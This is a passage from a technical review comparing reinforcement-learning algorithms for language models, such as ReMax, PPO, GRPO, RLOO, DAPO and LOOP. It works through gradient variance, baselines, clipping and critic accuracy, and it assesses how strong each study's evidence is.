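where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, $T$ the response length, $S$ a limit on the gradient of one token's log-probability, and $N$ the number of responses. This shows that the noise stays bounded, not that it falls. Without a baseline, the same argument gives a limit four times lower. A second result shows that ReMax converges to a point where the expected gradient is zero, which need not be the best policy. It assumes a simplified policy with separate weights for every possible context.

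The only result that compares ReMax's variance with plain REINFORCE's covers a single prompt with two possible responses. Let the better response have reward $r_1$ and probability $p$, and let the other have reward $r_2 < r_1$, with both rewards positive. Using a baseline $b$ changes the variance by

$$\mathrm{Var}_b - \mathrm{Var}_0 = 2p(1-p)\,b\,\big[\,b - 2(1-p)\,r_1 - 2p\,r_2\,\big].$$

If $p$ is below 0.5, the greedy response is the worse one, so $b = r_2$. The bracket is then always negative, and the baseline reduces the variance. If $p$ is above 0.5, $b = r_1$, and the variance falls only while

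$$p < \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r_2}{2(r_1 - r_2)}.$$

This is the condition in the paper's appendix, and it follows from the algebra. The main text has $r_1$ instead of $r_2$ in the numerator, which must be a mistake. That version would put the threshold above 1 and rule out any increase in variance, but Li and colleagues say in the same passage that an increase is possible.

Under the correct condition, the baseline always helps when the worse reward is at least half the better one. With rewards of 1 and 0.1, it helps only up to $p = 0.56$. With pass-or-fail rewards, the greedy baseline never helps. It changes nothing when the greedy response fails and adds variance when that response succeeds. This case falls just outside the stated assumption because $r_2$ is 0.

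The comparison between ReMax and plain REINFORCE depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, because adding 10 to every reward leaves ReMax's updates unchanged but makes REINFORCE's noisier. Li and colleagues assume positive rewards "without loss of generality", although their own reward model gave many negative scores.

The ReMax paper acknowledges that the greedy baseline can add variance once the policy strongly favours the better response, and shows that the mean reward has the same weakness. It suggests that slower learning at that stage may help by limiting over-optimisation of the reward model. But noise is a poor way to do this, because it also slows real improvements.

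The two-response case exaggerates the problem for language models. When only two responses exist and one is likely, the rare one has a much larger log-probability gradient and causes most of the noise. A real prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, each rare, so correct and incorrect ones need not differ much in gradient size.

### When the greedy reward misses the mean

A simpler calculation is more informative for pass-or-fail rewards. It assumes that the size of a response's log-probability gradient is unrelated to its reward. The noise per trained response is then proportional to the average of $(R-b)^2$, apart from a term that hardly differs between unbiased baselines.

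If the policy solves a prompt in 30% of samples, its mean reward on that prompt is 0.3. But if the greedy response fails, the baseline is 0, and the 70% of samples that are wrong contribute nothing to the policy gradient. The table gives the average of $(R-b)^2$ for this prompt and two others.

| Baseline | 10% solved | 30% solved | 50% solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean reward | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
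| Greedy response, fails | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Greedy response, succeeds | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| One other sampled response (RLOO, $G=2$) | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Three other sampled responses (RLOO, $G=4$) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

For prompts solved 70% or 90% of the time, the figures are the same with the two greedy rows swapped. When the greedy response has the more common outcome, its reward is a good baseline on very hard and very easy prompts, slightly better than the average of three samples. It is worse than that average on prompts of medium difficulty, and much worse when the greedy response has the less common outcome.

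That can happen even on a prompt the policy usually solves. Suppose the policy starts with one approach 40% of the time and always fails with it, and starts with each of two other approaches 30% of the time and always succeeds with them. The greedy response takes the most likely approach and fails, so the baseline is 0 although the mean reward is 0.6.

With a learned reward model, the baseline does not have to be exact. Li and colleagues shortened the greedy response but kept the trained response at full length. Limiting the greedy response to 128 tokens instead of 256 gave comparable results, but limiting it to 64 hurt performance significantly. The gradient estimate stays unbiased at every limit, so the 64-token baseline probably hurt performance by adding noise.

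Later work on a different task also found that noise makes up much of the gradient. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO. As they raised the batch from 512 to 8,192 responses, the gradient's size fell roughly as the batch size to the power −0.47. Pure noise would give −0.5. In that setting, even large batches therefore left plenty of noise for better baselines to remove.

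### The comparison with PPO

The main quality test used Llama-2-7B and the HH dataset. Li and colleagues used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. The reward model reached only 63% accuracy on held-out preference pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

PPO and ReMax started from the same fine-tuned model and ran for one epoch with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.1. PPO made one pass over each batch of responses, which gives clipping little effect. The published training settings don't include PPO's $\lambda$. They include three values tried for DPO's main coefficient, but no search over PPO's settings.

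During training, ReMax and PPO reached comparable rewards on 500 test prompts. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the supervised model's on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Win rate over the supervised model |
|---|---|
| DPO | 68.3% |
| PPO | 78.3% |
| ReMax | 81.4% |
| DPO, then ReMax | 84.7% |

ReMax leads PPO by 3.1 points. If we treat the two win rates as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could easily account for the lead. ReMax's 13.1-point lead over DPO is too large to be noise in the test set. Li and colleagues mention three random seeds for the Llama-2 experiments in one place and average the reward curves over five in another. They saw no significant difference between seeds, but they give no spread for the win rates.

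Using the same KL weight, $\beta$, for both methods may also have favoured ReMax. In PPO, each token's update counts the KL penalties on that token and all later ones. Li and colleagues also describe a lighter form that counts only the token's own penalty. When they tried both forms in ReMax, they had to cut $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 for PPO's form to perform comparably. The settings suggest that the main ReMax run used the lighter form at 0.1. If so, PPO trained under a much stronger penalty at the same $\beta$.

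PPO still worked well in the ReMax study, winning 78.3% of comparisons. It won only 32% in the Cohere study, although both studies used HH data and Llama models with about 7 billion parameters. The two win rates aren't directly comparable because the studies used different test prompts and comparison responses. But PPO's success in the ReMax study is further evidence that the Cohere result on Llama came from a poorly configured or unlucky run.

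Li and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, GPT-2 learned to complete film reviews with positive sentiment, and ReMax reached a reward comparable with PPO's. In the other, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct against a stronger public reward model, UltraRM-13B, and raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 92.78% to 94.78%, this time against an older OpenAI model. The 94.78% figure is the best of nine runs with different prompt sets and sizes, all on a single seed. For each prompt set, the win rate fell when they increased the number of prompts from 20,000 to 40,000, which they attribute to over-optimisation. The Mistral experiment shows that ReMax can improve a strong model, but it had no PPO run to compare the improvement with.

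### ReMax's place beside RLOO and GRPO

The 2023 study compared ReMax with PPO, DPO and plain REINFORCE, so it contains no direct evidence about RLOO or GRPO. Its PPO results also can't be combined with those from the Cohere study to compare ReMax with RLOO, because PPO worked in only one of the two studies. ReMax roughly tied with PPO in the 2023 study, and RLOO beat PPO by 10 to 32 points in the Cohere study, which would put RLOO far ahead of ReMax only if the two PPO runs were equivalent.

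Li and colleagues' 2026 batch-size paper, whose first author also led the ReMax study, classes ReMax with PPO as a method that trains on one response per prompt, but its experiments use GRPO and PPO, so they don't provide the missing comparison. He and colleagues' prediction that PPO will come out ahead is a conjecture, not a measured result. Ranking ReMax against RLOO or GRPO requires training them side by side with the same starting model, reward and KL penalty. The noise calculation above suggests that the result would depend on the prompts, with ReMax weakest where the policy succeeds about half the time.

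## DeepSeek's case for GRPO and its later comparison with PPO

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024 as a replacement for PPO that needs fewer computing resources, but did not test the two against each other. It published a comparison in 2025, and the results favour GRPO more for convenience than for performance.

### The 2024 experiments

*DeepSeekMath* gives a third reason for replacing the critic with a group average, besides the critic's size and the difficulty of training it. The paper argues that comparing responses within a group suits reward models, which typically learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. This reason fits DeepSeek's own experiment poorly, because its learned reward model was trained on labels that came from checking whether answers were correct, not from people's preferences.

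The main run started from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, a model already fine-tuned on worked solutions. It used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). The policy generated 64 responses per question, each up to 1,024 tokens, and trained on batches of 1,024 with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a KL weight of 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. When the researchers sampled several answers per question, the majority answer was correct more often than before training, but the chance that at least one answer was correct did not rise. GRPO seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

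None of the training runs the researchers describe used PPO. Their results table includes two 7B models that other teams trained with PPO, WizardMath-v1.1 and Math-Shepherd-Mistral, which both scored 33.0% on MATH. But DeepSeek's model had already reached 46.8% before GRPO training began, so most of its final lead over them did not come from GRPO.

The researchers used a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters to compare GRPO with two forms of rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which trains only on responses with correct answers. Plain RFT takes its responses from the starting model, while online RFT takes them from the model as it is being trained. GRPO performed best, followed by online RFT and then plain RFT.

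Online RFT gives every correct response the same weight and ignores the wrong ones, so it is essentially REINFORCE with a pass-or-fail reward and no baseline. Like ReMax's win over plain REINFORCE, GRPO's win over online RFT therefore suggests that a baseline helps, not that a group average beats a critic. Even this is uncertain, because online RFT used a rule to judge answers and GRPO used the learned reward model.

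GRPO did better still with a reward model that scored each reasoning step. In that version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones, so credit can vary within a response. PPO's critic is also meant to vary credit in this way. The result suggests that such detailed credit helped on this task, but it doesn't show whether a critic can learn to assign it from final rewards alone.

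### DeepSeek's PPO runs at two values of λ

DeepSeek later trained its reasoning models with GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards without fine-tuning on example solutions. In 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that GRPO works at scale, but DeepSeek reports no PPO run of the same size.

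The direct comparison is in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*. It used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained this model on MATH with GRPO and with PPO at two values of $\lambda$:

| PPO setting | Result against GRPO |
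|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | Considerably worse |
| $\lambda = 1$ | Close to GRPO |

DeepSeek plots the scores without listing them, and does not report how many seeds it used or how many responses it sampled per prompt. Even so, PPO's large deficit at $\lambda = 0.95$ nearly disappeared once the critic served only as a baseline, so the deficit came mostly from bootstrapping. In the Cohere study's dialogue experiments, PPO's reward likewise fell with each reduction in $\lambda$.

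DeepSeek argues that long reasoning makes it especially hard for a critic to predict success, because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. But the critic only needs to predict the success rate from the current point in the response, including the chance that the model corrects itself. If the early text reveals little about the outcome, the best prediction is close to the prompt's average success rate, which GRPO's group average also estimates. An accurate critic would then help little but do no harm. The harm comes from an inaccurate critic combined with a $\lambda$ that lets its errors into the policy's update.

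These results support the claim that GRPO needs less tuning than PPO to reach about the same performance, but they do not show that its best achievable performance is higher. DeepSeek accepts that well-tuned PPO can perform comparably, and argues for GRPO because PPO requires more tuning and the training of a second network. The small gap that remained at $\lambda = 1$ could come from chance, other PPO settings or the different placement of the KL penalty.

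GRPO also saves less tuning than it first appears to. DeepSeek notes that 0.95 is the default in most open-source PPO implementations, so anyone running PPO with default settings would probably have seen the large gap, but changing that one setting removes most of it. GRPO has sensitive settings too. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the clipping limit as crucial to training.

### What separates GRPO from RLOO

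Like GRPO, RLOO avoids the critic. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* describes the two methods' advantage calculations as almost identical in modern implementations. Apart from the KL penalty, any real difference between them must come from dividing by the standard deviation, dividing by response length, or clipping.

The name "GRPO" does not show which of these a run used. For example, the training runs in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) are labeled GRPO but divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by each response's own length. A comparison with "GRPO" may therefore involve a version that lacks one of the algorithm's original features.

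The Dr. GRPO study by Liu and colleagues (2025) and *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team led by Alibaba researchers, both tested these features. Neither study describes an RLOO run, so they are evidence about RLOO only where it shares features with the algorithms they trained.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

With pass-or-fail rewards, the number of responses per prompt limits how much extra weight this division can give to very easy and very hard prompts. The most lopsided group that still produces an update has one correct response or one wrong one, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. An evenly split group has a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore raises the lopsided group's weight, relative to the even one, by at most

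$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \frac{G}{2\sqrt{G-1}}.$$

| Responses per prompt | Maximum extra weight |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 times |
| 8 | 1.51 times |
| 16 | 2.07 times |
| 64 | 4.03 times |

With eight responses per prompt, using GRPO's advantage instead of RLOO's changes the relative weight of prompts by at most about half, but with 64 responses the change can be much larger.

Liu and colleagues' experiments can't isolate this effect, because Dr. GRPO removes both the division by the standard deviation and the division by length. Qwen2.5-1.5B performed about as well on reasoning with Dr. GRPO as with GRPO, but its wrong responses were shorter. They saw the same difference in length with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further trained on mathematical text. Removing the length division is the more likely cause of the shorter responses in both models, since that division affects length directly.

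Their best-known result, 43.3% on the 2024 AIME with a 7B model, does not separate the effects of the two changes either, because they compare that model with ones from other projects, not with a GRPO run on the same data. The competition also has only 30 problems, so 43.3% amounts to 13 correct answers.

The Alibaba team tested the standard deviation separately. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both base models and "aligned" versions that had been through post-training. Each batch had 128 prompts with eight responses each, and they used no KL penalty. The training sets contained 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems, and the tests covered six mathematics benchmarks. The published settings list one random seed, and the results appear as curves.

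In the first test, they removed the standard deviation from a version that computed it across the whole batch. On easy problems, this made training more stable and improved accuracy, but on hard problems it made little difference. The team's explanation is that nearly all responses to easy problems soon earn the same reward, so the standard deviation becomes small and dividing by it makes the updates too large. If 95% of the responses in a batch are correct, for example, the division multiplies advantages by 4.6.

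This test does not address Liu and colleagues' objection. A standard deviation for the whole batch is the same for every prompt, so it changes the size of the update without favouring easy or hard prompts. The description of the test is also inconsistent. The team presents it as a change to batch-level normalization, but the formula for the version without the standard deviation subtracts the group's average reward. If the runs followed that formula, the baseline changed as well.

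Their second test is more useful for comparing GRPO with RLOO. Both versions subtracted the group's average reward, but one then divided by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, and the other by the batch's. The batch version did better on both sizes of base model. Because its divisor is the same for every prompt, it weights prompts as RLOO does, so the result favours RLOO's weighting over GRPO's.

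However, the improvement may come from smaller gradients rather than from the weighting. The Alibaba team give this explanation, saying that smaller gradients prevent excessive updates. Rewards usually vary more across a batch than within a group, so the batch version usually divides by a larger number, which shrinks the gradients. A GRPO run with a lower learning rate would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

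### Length and clipping

The Alibaba team also compared two ways of averaging over tokens. Sequence-level averaging, GRPO's original method, divides each response's contribution by its own length. Token-level averaging divides by the total number of tokens, so a token in a long response counts as much as one in a short response. The 8B base model learned faster and reached higher accuracy with token-level averaging, especially on hard problems. The aligned 8B model did better on most datasets with sequence-level averaging.

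Dividing by response length may distort the objective, as Liu and colleagues argue, but removing that division did not help every starting model. The two studies also replaced it differently. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, while the other study divides by the total length of the responses in each group, which still gives less weight per token to prompts with long responses.

Clipping had little effect in the single-update *DeepSeekMath* run, but it mattered more in the R1 runs. For R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, so by the last batch the policy had been updated 15 times since the responses were generated. DeepSeek set the clipping limit $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, compared with the usual 0.2. It reports that a lower value can remove the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher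 one may make training unstable.

With $\varepsilon = 10$, the allowed range for the probability ratio is −9 to 11. A ratio cannot be negative, so the lower limit never applies, and responses with negative advantages are never clipped. If DeepSeek computed the ratio separately for each token, the upper limit would rarely have applied either, and this stage of R1's training would have had almost no clipping. But the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the ratio for the whole response. An average rise of 0.24% in each token's probability would then be enough to reach the upper limit in a 1,000-token response.

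The Alibaba team raised only the upper clipping limit, starting from 0.2, and found that the best value depended on the model. For base models, raising it had little effect or reduced accuracy, because clipping already affected only about 0.3% of the data. For aligned models, it preserved more variety in the responses and improved accuracy. The 4B model did best at 0.32, the highest value they tried, and the 8B model at 0.28. At 0.2, clipping often affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which tend to begin a new step in an argument. They did not test training without clipping, which is how Ahmadian and colleagues originally ran RLOO.

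### Lite PPO, a near relative of RLOO

The Alibaba team combined the two changes that had worked best on base models and called the result Lite PPO. Unlike PPO, it has no critic, but it keeps PPO's clipped ratio. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and averages the loss over tokens. Within a batch, its advantages equal RLOO's times a constant, so the main differences from RLOO are the clipping and the token averaging.

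Lite PPO outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on the base models. With the 4B model, its accuracy kept rising while the other two peaked and then collapsed. Dr. GRPO is even closer to RLOO, differing mainly in clipping, and it roughly matched GRPO's reasoning performance. The evidence for Lite PPO's lead is also weak. The team lists only one seed, so the collapses could be partly luck, and they chose Lite PPO's two components using the same models, training problems and benchmarks they then used to compare it with GRPO.

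## Comparisons on puzzles, arithmetic, language understanding and app tasks

Four smaller studies compared policy-gradient methods on tasks where a program can check the result, and they ranked the methods differently. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a model on logic puzzles and ranked PPO first and GRPO last. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, found no significant difference between PPO and GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic game. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, also trained on Countdown but tested the models on other benchmarks, where DAPO did best. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained agents to do everyday tasks in apps and introduced LOOP, which combines RLOO's advantage with PPO's clipping.

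| Study | Policy | Trained on | Measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Knights and Knaves puzzles | The same kind of puzzle | PPO above REINFORCE++ above GRPO |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B | Countdown | Countdown | Reward of 0.5747 for GRPO and 0.5665 for PPO |
| Lian | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Countdown | Four other benchmarks | PPO and GRPO within 1.1 points; DAPO highest or tied |
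| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | AppWorld tasks | AppWorld tasks | Token-level LOOP above RLOO |

### Logic puzzles

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out from their statements who is which. Xie and colleagues generated fewer than 5,000 of these puzzles, with three to seven characters each. The starting model solved 19% of puzzles on average, and their main training run raised this to 89%.

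That run used a modified version of REINFORCE++, another critic-free method. As Lian describes it, REINFORCE++ normalizes rewards across a batch of prompts rather than within the responses to one prompt. Its baseline is therefore the same for easy and hard puzzles.

In Xie and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, PPO reached the highest accuracy and reward but trained much more slowly than REINFORCE++. GRPO did worst on nearly every measure. They show these results as smoothed curves and don't give final scores or the number of seeds. Their settings table covers only REINFORCE++, so PPO's $\lambda$ is unknown. They call PPO's advantage significant but report no statistical test.

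REINFORCE++ finished behind PPO but ahead of GRPO. Like GRPO, it has no critic, so at least part of the gap between PPO and GRPO must come from something other than the critic. The KL penalty probably doesn't explain why GRPO did worse than REINFORCE++. The modified REINFORCE++ puts the penalty in the loss and estimates it with GRPO's formula, so the two methods should have handled it the same way.

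The reward may have caused GRPO trouble. A response in the correct format earned 1 point, plus 2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one or −2 for one the checker could not read, for totals of 3, −0.5 and −1. For example, a policy might write eight responses to a hard puzzle, seven of them wrong but readable.

| Eighth response | Its reward | Reward minus group average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
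| Correct | 3 | 3.06 | 2.65 |
| Unreadable answer | −1 | −0.44 | −2.65 |

The correct response is seven times as far from its group's average as the unreadable one, but GRPO gives both advantages of the same size. On puzzles that the policy cannot yet solve, GRPO would therefore penalize a formatting error as strongly as it rewards a rare solution on other puzzles. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as REINFORCE++ does, preserves the seven-to-one ratio. Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation, which they could have done by running GRPO without dividing by each group's standard deviation.

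PPO may have beaten REINFORCE++ because its critic identified which steps in a solution mattered, or because the critic gave each puzzle its own baseline, which REINFORCE++ lacks. Such a baseline would be easy to learn here, because a puzzle with seven characters is visibly harder than one with three. An RLOO run would have helped separate the two explanations, since RLOO has a baseline for each prompt but does not assign credit to individual tokens. Without that run, the experiment shows that PPO can beat GRPO on a reasoning task, but not that it beats critic-free methods in general.

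### Countdown as both training task and test

In a Countdown problem, the model must combine a few given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Kim and colleagues used Countdown to study whether reinforcement learning makes a model reason in a more conversational style. They chose PPO for their main experiments because earlier work had found it more stable across settings. They also compared it with GRPO as a preliminary check.

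After 250 training steps on Qwen-2.5-3B, PPO scored 0.5665 and GRPO 0.5747. These are rewards, not accuracies. The reward was

$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{correct format}.$$

GRPO has no meaningful lead under either of two readings of the scores. If both models always used the correct format, the scores correspond to accuracies of 51.8% and 52.7%. That gap of 0.9 percentage points would be about nine of the 1,024 problems in the study's validation set, and it is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which would be about 2.2 points. The models could also have been equally accurate, with GRPO using the correct format 8 percentage points more often.

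This result is useful because the policy was trained and tested on the same task, so the comparison could have revealed an algorithm that learned the task faster. But a single comparison at 250 steps cannot rule out a difference of a few points in either direction, or one that appears only later in training. The fine-tuning data used before reinforcement learning did make a visible difference, with accuracy rising faster after fine-tuning on example dialogues than after fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems written in a single voice.

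### Countdown training tested on other benchmarks

Lian tested whether training on Countdown improves reasoning on other tasks, and whether the choice of algorithm matters. The tests were GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, BBH for multi-step reasoning, and MMLU-Pro, a language-understanding benchmark with ten answer options per question. DAPO ran without its usual filter, which removes groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

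| Benchmark | Starting model | PPO | GRPO | DAPO, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BBH | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, PPO improved on the starting model by 1.6 points, GRPO by 2.0 and DAPO by 3.2. Gains this small leave little room for one algorithm to beat another. PPO scored slightly higher than GRPO on MATH and slightly lower on the other three, which gives no reason to prefer either.

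DAPO's lead over GRPO is harder to dismiss as noise, mainly because of MMLU-Pro. That benchmark has about 12,000 questions, so sampling error in the test set is unlikely to explain DAPO's 1.8-point lead. Its 2.5-point lead on GSM8K is weaker evidence, because it is only a little larger than the standard error of the difference, about 2 points for 1,319 test problems. Either lead could still come from one lucky training run, because Lian reports no repeated runs with different seeds.

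Even if the lead is real, its cause is unclear. With the filter off, DAPO still differs from GRPO in three ways. It averages the loss over tokens instead of over responses, it allows larger increases in a token's probability before clipping, and it has no KL penalty. Lian also mentions an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, as an alternative to the filter. No experiment tests these changes one at a time on the four benchmarks.

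The settings of the three benchmarked models are also uncertain, because the description of their training gives the game and the software but not the number of responses per prompt, the KL weight $\beta$ or PPO's $\lambda$. Separate tests show that the first two affected GRPO. On Countdown, four responses per prompt did better than two, while eight did only marginally better than four. A $\beta$ of 0.0075 or 0.01 gave the best accuracy, and 0.04, the value DeepSeek used in its original experiment, made the model significantly worse. Someone who copied DeepSeek's value without tuning could therefore have concluded that GRPO does not work well on this game.

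An entropy bonus lowered PPO's accuracy in runs of 520 steps, and a higher learning rate made PPO learn faster but less steadily. Lian lists the bonus as a standard part of PPO but doesn't make clear whether the benchmarked PPO model used it. If it did, PPO's scores in the table may be too low.

How a model is evaluated can change its score by more than any of these algorithms did. When Lian raised the limit on response length for another small model from 2,500 tokens to 16,000, its accuracy on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 52.2% to 73.4%. All the models in the comparison had the same limit of 2,048 tokens, but it could still penalise an algorithm that teaches a model to write longer responses. DAPO's token averaging produced longer responses than GRPO, so the limit is more likely to have reduced DAPO's lead than to have created it.

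GRPO's responses became shorter when the KL penalty was weak, and some contained almost no reasoning. The Dr. GRPO study found that dividing by response length made wrong answers longer, because it weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. The two findings are compatible, since the division also gives each token of a short correct answer a larger reward. This can make responses shorter overall on a simple game that the policy often wins. The weaker penalty for long wrong answers can matter more on competition mathematics, where the policy often fails. A weak KL penalty also makes it easier for the policy to lose the written reasoning it started with.

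Lian's test of DAPO's filter is less convincing. With eight responses per prompt, accuracy stopped improving after about 75 steps with the filter on and ended lower than without it. Lian's explanation is that the filter can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. DAPO's published filter cannot do this, because it keeps or discards all the responses to a prompt together. Either the code in this experiment worked differently or the explanation is mistaken. The result counts against DAPO's own filter only in the second case.

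### App tasks

In the AppWorld benchmark, an agent does everyday digital tasks by writing Python code, running it against simulated apps and reading the output. An attempt can take dozens of these turns, and unit tests then check whether the apps are in the right state. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with PPO, RLOO, GRPO and LOOP, using six attempts per task for the critic-free methods.

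Critic-free methods are less suited to AppWorld than to single-response tasks. The ReMax paper argued for dropping the critic on the assumption that only the policy's own tokens extend the text. In AppWorld, the apps' output is also added, and a mistake in an early turn can spoil all the later ones. An accurate critic could update its prediction of the final score after every turn. RLOO compares only final scores, so a good decision in a failed attempt gets the same negative advantage as the mistake that caused the failure.

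LOOP and RLOO use the same baseline, so the baseline cannot explain why one performs better than the other. LOOP's clipped objective allows several updates from the same batch of attempts, and with only one update per batch, LOOP becomes RLOO. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its AppWorld agents with one update per batch to save computation. It calls the method LOOP but notes that the agents are effectively trained with RLOO. It attributes the better results of token-level LOOP to the reuse of attempts.

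Clipping each token separately matters here because attempts are so long. A limit on the probability ratio of the whole attempt, like the one in Hugging Face's RLOO, could exclude most attempts from training after the first update. With a limit for each token, the algorithm can still learn from an attempt when a few of its tokens have reached the limit.

Partial rewards make GRPO's division by the standard deviation riskier, because it can exaggerate small differences in reward. In the 2026 study, the reward is the fraction of unit tests that an attempt passes. If one of six attempts passes 90% of the tests and the other five pass 80%, GRPO gives them the same advantages as if one had passed every test and the others none.

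Chen and colleagues report error margins from five evaluations of one trained checkpoint, so the margins show how much a finished agent's score varies between evaluations, but not how much it would change if the training were repeated. Even a gap well outside these margins could be smaller than the difference between two training runs of the same algorithm. The 2025 scores are also no longer the best for trained agents on this benchmark. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports that its method, CANOPY, outperforms the other trained agents in its comparison while using one of the smallest models.

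### What could explain the different orders

PPO clearly beat GRPO on logic puzzles but tied with it on Countdown. The type of reward, the evaluation task and the starting model do not explain the different results. Both experiments checked answers with a rule rather than a learned reward model, gave credit for correct formatting, and measured performance on the task used for training. The puzzle study started from an instruction-tuned model and the Countdown check from a base model, but Xie and colleagues found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained almost identically on the puzzles.

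Response length does not explain the difference in any simple way either. Responses to the puzzles grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens in the main run. In DeepSeek's mathematics experiment, PPO lost to GRPO when $\lambda$ was 0.95, a setting that makes PPO rely more on the critic as responses get longer. Long responses should therefore have hurt PPO on the puzzles, but it won. Either the puzzle run used a $\lambda$ close to 1 or its critic was unusually accurate, which is plausible for a narrow set of puzzles whose difficulty is easy to see from the prompt.

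The remaining possible explanations are the size of the model, the tuning of each algorithm and the scale of the reward. The reward is the most specific of these, because the puzzle study's three-level score can make GRPO give too much weight to unreadable answers, while format counted for only a tenth of the total reward in the Countdown study. GRPO would still give full-sized advantages to a group of wrong Countdown answers that differ only in format, so the problem differs between the studies only in degree. Rerunning the puzzle experiment with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else would test this explanation directly.

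The puzzle study and Lian's benchmark scores conflict less than their rankings suggest, because an algorithm can learn its training task much better than another without improving more on unrelated tests. Lian's final comparison covers only benchmarks other than Countdown, so it does not show whether PPO or GRPO was better at Countdown.

Lian's instruction-tuned model did better with DAPO, which averages the loss over tokens, than with GRPO. This also seems to contradict the Alibaba team's experiments, in which an aligned 8-billion-parameter model did better on most datasets when the loss was averaged over each response first. But DAPO also had looser clipping, which the Alibaba team found helped aligned models, and that change could explain the whole improvement. DAPO's removal of the KL penalty could account for much of the difference if GRPO ran with $\beta$ at 0.04. It is a less likely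 explanation if GRPO ran with a well-chosen $\beta$, since reducing $\beta$ below 0.0075 brought no further gain in Lian's own test.

PPO's clipping and probability ratio become useful when an algorithm learns repeatedly from the same responses. This would explain why LOOP outperformed RLOO even though removing both components did no harm in the Cohere study, which took only two gradient steps on each batch and so left them little to correct. In AppWorld, one attempt can require dozens of rounds of code and output, so reusing it saves more generation than reusing a short chat reply. LOOP's lead is therefore evidence for reusing long attempts with per-token clipping, but it doesn't show whether a critic would have provided a better baseline.

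Only PPO's lead on the puzzles, DAPO's on MMLU-Pro and token-level LOOP's over RLOO look too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. With one run per algorithm, variation between training runs could still reverse even these rankings. In the TL;DR reproduction by Huang and colleagues, four PPO runs with the smallest model differed only in random seed, and two of them ended up producing unusable text.

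## Long reasoning runs: how accurate critics are and what repairing them changed

Whether a critic helps or hurts PPO depends on how accurate its predictions are. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured this accuracy by sampling 256 continuations from the policy at each of several positions between the reasoning steps of a solution. The share of continuations that end in the correct answer closely estimates the position's true value, which the critic is trained to predict.

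The critic for a 7-billion-parameter model training on MATH predicted values poorly. Few of its predictions fell within 0.05 of the true value at first, and the share rose to only about 65%. It often rated hopeless positions as promising and vice versa. Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same position and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did so about one time in five, no better than random guessing. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suggest that early steps resemble the critic's training data, so it can rely on memorisation there, while later steps vary more.

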